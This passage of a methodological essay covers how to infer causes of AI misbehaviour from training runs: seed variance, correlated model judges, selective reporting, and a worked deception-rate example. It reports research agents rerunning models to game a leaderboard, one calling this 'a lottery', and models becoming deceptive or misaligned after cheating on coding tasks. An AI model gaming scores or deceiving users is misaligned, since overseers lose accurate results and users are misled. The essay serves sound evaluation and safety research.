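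| Simulated skies (microwave background) | A feature is unusual | A trusted theory of chance and a full list of tests | No theory, though a developer can keep the list | Ordinary runs keep producing "anomalies" | Statistical |
| Large ensembles (climate) | Chance alone can change the outcome by this much | Simulated chance matches real chance | Only through smaller models | Repeated runs differ by more or less than predicted | External |
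| A world without the cause (heatwave) | The cause made the event this much more probable | A credible model of that world | Partly, through reruns of late stages | The answer depends on the choice of curve | Statistical |
| Pooling (small training runs) | The recipe should give this result | Small runs resemble the large one | Often for loss, less often for behaviour | A medium-sized run misses the prediction | External |
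| Independent traces (Chicxulub) | A particular event happened | Traces don't share a source of error | Partly | One fault could explain several traces | Internal |
| Process tracing (GPT-4o) | A particular cause acted in this run | Saved records and a full list of rival causes | Often for developers, seldom for outsiders | An expected intermediate step is missing | Internal |
| Counting origins (evolution) | Two traits tend to go together | Several separate origins | Seldom, because models share data and methods | The link disappears among unrelated models | Internal |
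| Reruns from saved states (evolution) | A change matters from this point on | A complete saved state and a fairly common outcome | Yes for short late stages | Unchanged reruns don't reproduce the original result | External |
| Correcting for selection (origin of life) | The evidence is this strong once unseen cases count | Knowing which outcomes would go unseen | Yes for developers, no for outsiders | Unpublished runs differ from published ones | Internal |

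No method in the table protects construct validity. If a test counts honest mistakes as lies, every rerun will repeat the error.

Reruns from a checkpoint are at the right scale, but they all share one history up to that checkpoint. Small runs from scratch add separate histories, though at the wrong scale. An effect that appears in both kinds of run is much better supported than one that appears in only one of them.

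### Better records, but no theory

A developer can question a finished model millions of times, and each conversation starts from the same weights. The developer can therefore run a trial like SAMSON on the model without any carryover between conversations. For example, to find out whether mentioning a deadline makes the model lie more, the developer could add a deadline to a random half of 10,000 conversations. The result would show how deadlines affect this model, but not which part of training caused this effect.

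Researchers may also be tempted to run more conversations with one model instead of training more models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that testing a model many times takes little compute compared with retraining it, so most of the paper's results come from a single model.

Geologists depend on whatever traces survive, but a developer can decide in advance to save the data order, the rewards and frequent checkpoints. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used checkpoints to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws makes some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before its other answers became significantly worse. This counts against the idea that learning the task is enough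 to cause the misalignment. The timing varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with another.

Cosmologists can simulate skies because their theory predicts how much each pattern should vary. No accepted theory predicts how often models trained with a given recipe will deceive people, so researchers have to use other training runs to estimate how much that rate varies.

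Training recipes also change from one frontier run to the next, whereas simulated skies all follow the same physical laws. König and colleagues report that conclusions about which training data is best can reverse when other settings change. So last year's model is a poor guide to what this year's model would have been like without a particular change.

Outsiders are even worse off, because developers routinely keep the size of their proprietary models secret and often don't disclose the mix of training data even when they publish the weights. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most of the providers it tested don't let users set a random seed, so an outsider can't reliably reproduce even a single answer.

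### Repeated looking

A developer can test a model for dozens of behaviours, at many checkpoints and under many settings. Each combination is another chance to find something striking, and cosmologists likewise had many chances when they looked over their maps.

The test settings alone can make a large difference to a model's score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine fairly small models on mathematics problems. When they changed only the random seed used to generate the answers, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Averaging at least ten runs of a test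 removes much of the variation from the seed, but doesn't correct the bias introduced if someone chooses the temperature after seeing the scores.

The choice of questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. The study that discovered emergent misalignment featured eight questions that its researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on those eight but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

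AI research systems can check results repeatedly much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had run the same model again for another chance at a high score, which one agent called "a lottery" in its reasoning. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

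An honest search causes the same problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the winner would appear about 5 points better than its true value. To address this, they held one test back from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then checked the chosen method with an automated audit that they had not used to make the choice.

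Retraining with a new seed can also change a conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models with two seeds each. Two models showed emergent misalignment both times, and three showed it with only one of the seeds, so a researcher who had trained those three once could have reached either conclusion. In the reinforcement learning runs in *Why2Speak* (2026), one reward had a statistically significant effect in every run compared with that run's own controls, but the effect was positive with two seeds and negative with the third. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the fine-tuning seed.

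Ability seems to vary less. Three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by only 1.6 to 2 points, and most of that was noise in the tests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code, whose scores had a standard deviation of half a point or less across three seeds. But in the same experiment, the rate at which programs failed by exceeding resource limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points under one training condition and 3.3 under another. A particular kind of behaviour can therefore vary between runs even when the test score is stable.

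### Shared ancestry

If three developers' models all behave the same way, they may not be three independent confirmations, because the models may have learned from much of the same text or from each other's outputs. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment on to a model trained on what it writes. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times the behavior arose separately, as with hair and milk glands in mammals.

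Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

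This matters when developers use several models as judges of another model's behaviour. The value of k judges whose errors are correlated is roughly

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

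Newer models may be worse in this respect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. The three were worth only 1.4 independent judges, although they come from different companies and were each right more than 90 per cent of the time. Two much smaller judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding less accurate open models to a panel of frontier judges doubled its effective size, but the majority vote of the three frontier models alone was still more accurate.

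A model used as a judge may also be biased towards related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own.

### Selective reporting

König and colleagues describe evidence that some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Suppose two recipes are equally good, and the scores of their variants have a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer tests a single variant and publishes its score, and a second publishes the best score of ten variants, the second developer's recipe will appear 4.6 points better on average. Someone who compares only published scores will probably credit the difference to the recipe.

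Public incidents are selected differently. The public learned about GPT-4o's flattery because users noticed it within days, which gave OpenAI good reason to explain itself. A developer that catches the same fault before release can fix it without telling anyone. Public incidents therefore likely over-represent faults that pre-release testing missed and ordinary users could easily notice, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often training goes wrong. An outsider can't correct the estimate without knowing how many runs and faults went unreported. A developer could largely solve this by listing its planned runs and tests in advance, then reporting all of them.

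### A deception score that rose from 4 to 9 per cent

Suppose a developer adds a new environment, a set of practice tasks with an automatic scorer, to a late stage of reinforcement learning. Before the change, the model deceives the user in 4 per cent of 1,000 test conversations. At the end of the run, it does so in 9 per cent of another 1,000. The developer wants to say that the environment made the model more deceptive. (All the figures for this developer are invented.)

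The 5-point rise may not be decisive, even though its estimated standard error is only 1.1. If the conversations are variations on a few dozen scenarios, the true standard error could be three times as large, and the rise would be only 1.5 standard errors.

The developer should also check that the test measures deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuning made all eight of its models less coherent. A judge could mistake a confused answer for a dishonest one. Agreement among three frontier models acting as judges would be weak evidence, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A better check would be for people to label a random sample of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each one.

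Next, the developer needs to know how much the score changes in ordinary training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats reruns of an unchanged recipe as the control condition for this reason. If similar stretches of training without the environment change the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation, including test error, is √(2² + 1.1²), or about 2.3. A rise of 5 points or more would then happen by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the developer tested 40 unrelated behaviours, including deception, the chance that at least one would rise this much relative to its normal variation is 44 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure applies only if the developer chose deception in advance.

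Reruns from a checkpoint can show whether the environment was the cause, and a few can be enough, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could cheat on, which made it misbehave elsewhere too. In five runs, its misalignment score ended between 0.25 and 0.36. In four others, the model had first trained on documents that presented this cheating as acceptable, and the scores ended between 0.37 and 0.55. Every score in the second group was higher than every score in the first. Only one of the 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of five and four gives that result, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This test compares whole runs, whereas the error bars in the paper's main chart pool conversations from all the runs, which can understate the variation between runs.

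The developer could start eight reruns from the checkpoint saved just before the change, four with the new environment and four without. The four without it should get the same amount of training on something similar, as a placebo. Jose and Stastny used a version of their coding problems with the loopholes removed. Suppose the scores are 7, 8, 10 and 11 per cent with the environment, and 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent without it. Every score with the environment is again higher than every score without it, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, as it would for a SAMSON patient's eight tablet months. The estimated effect is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.8 to 7.2. The developer should exclude the original run from this calculation because its high score prompted the investigation.

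These averages also allow the kind of attribution climate scientists make for a heatwave. The model deceives users in 9 per cent of conversations when trained with the environment and 4.5 per cent when trained without it, so the probability that the environment caused any given deception is at least 1 − 4.5 ÷ 9, or one half.

Process tracing could strengthen the case further. If the environment causes deception, deception should start to rise only after training in that environment begins. If this happens because the model learns to cheat on the tasks, deception should rise mainly in the reruns where it learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny found this pattern in misalignment, which did not rise comparably in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

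Other methods add less. Randomising individual tasks within the run wouldn't help with a general tendency like deception. Removing the environment and continuing to train would be informative if deception fell, but deception might persist even if the environment had caused it.

All eight reruns share one pretraining run, so they can't show that the environment would have the same effect on the next model. This could matter a good deal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models' patterns of refusal had a correlation of 0.98 when they shared a pretraining run, but 0.81 when they shared only the training data. Small models from several pretraining runs could help test whether the effect carries over, as could published results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that deception rose particularly consistently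 across its models after fine-tuning, though it used only one seed for each combination of model and data. Schreiber and Goldstein found only two consistent cases out of twelve, which is a reason for more caution.

How strongly the developer can word its claim depends on how much of this it has done:

| Evidence | Strongest fair wording |
|---|---|
| The two original scores, with a proper standard error | "This model's score on our deception test rose from 4% to 9%." |
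| Labels from people, and the normal variation of a test chosen in advance | "The model deceives users more often than before, and the rise is larger than we would usually expect by chance." |
| Eight reruns from the checkpoint, with matching traces | "Adding this environment at this point raises deception by about 2 to 7 points, and it probably caused much of the rise in the original run." |
| Similar results from several pretraining runs and model sizes, with every run reported | "This environment tends to increase deception in models trained on recipes like ours." |
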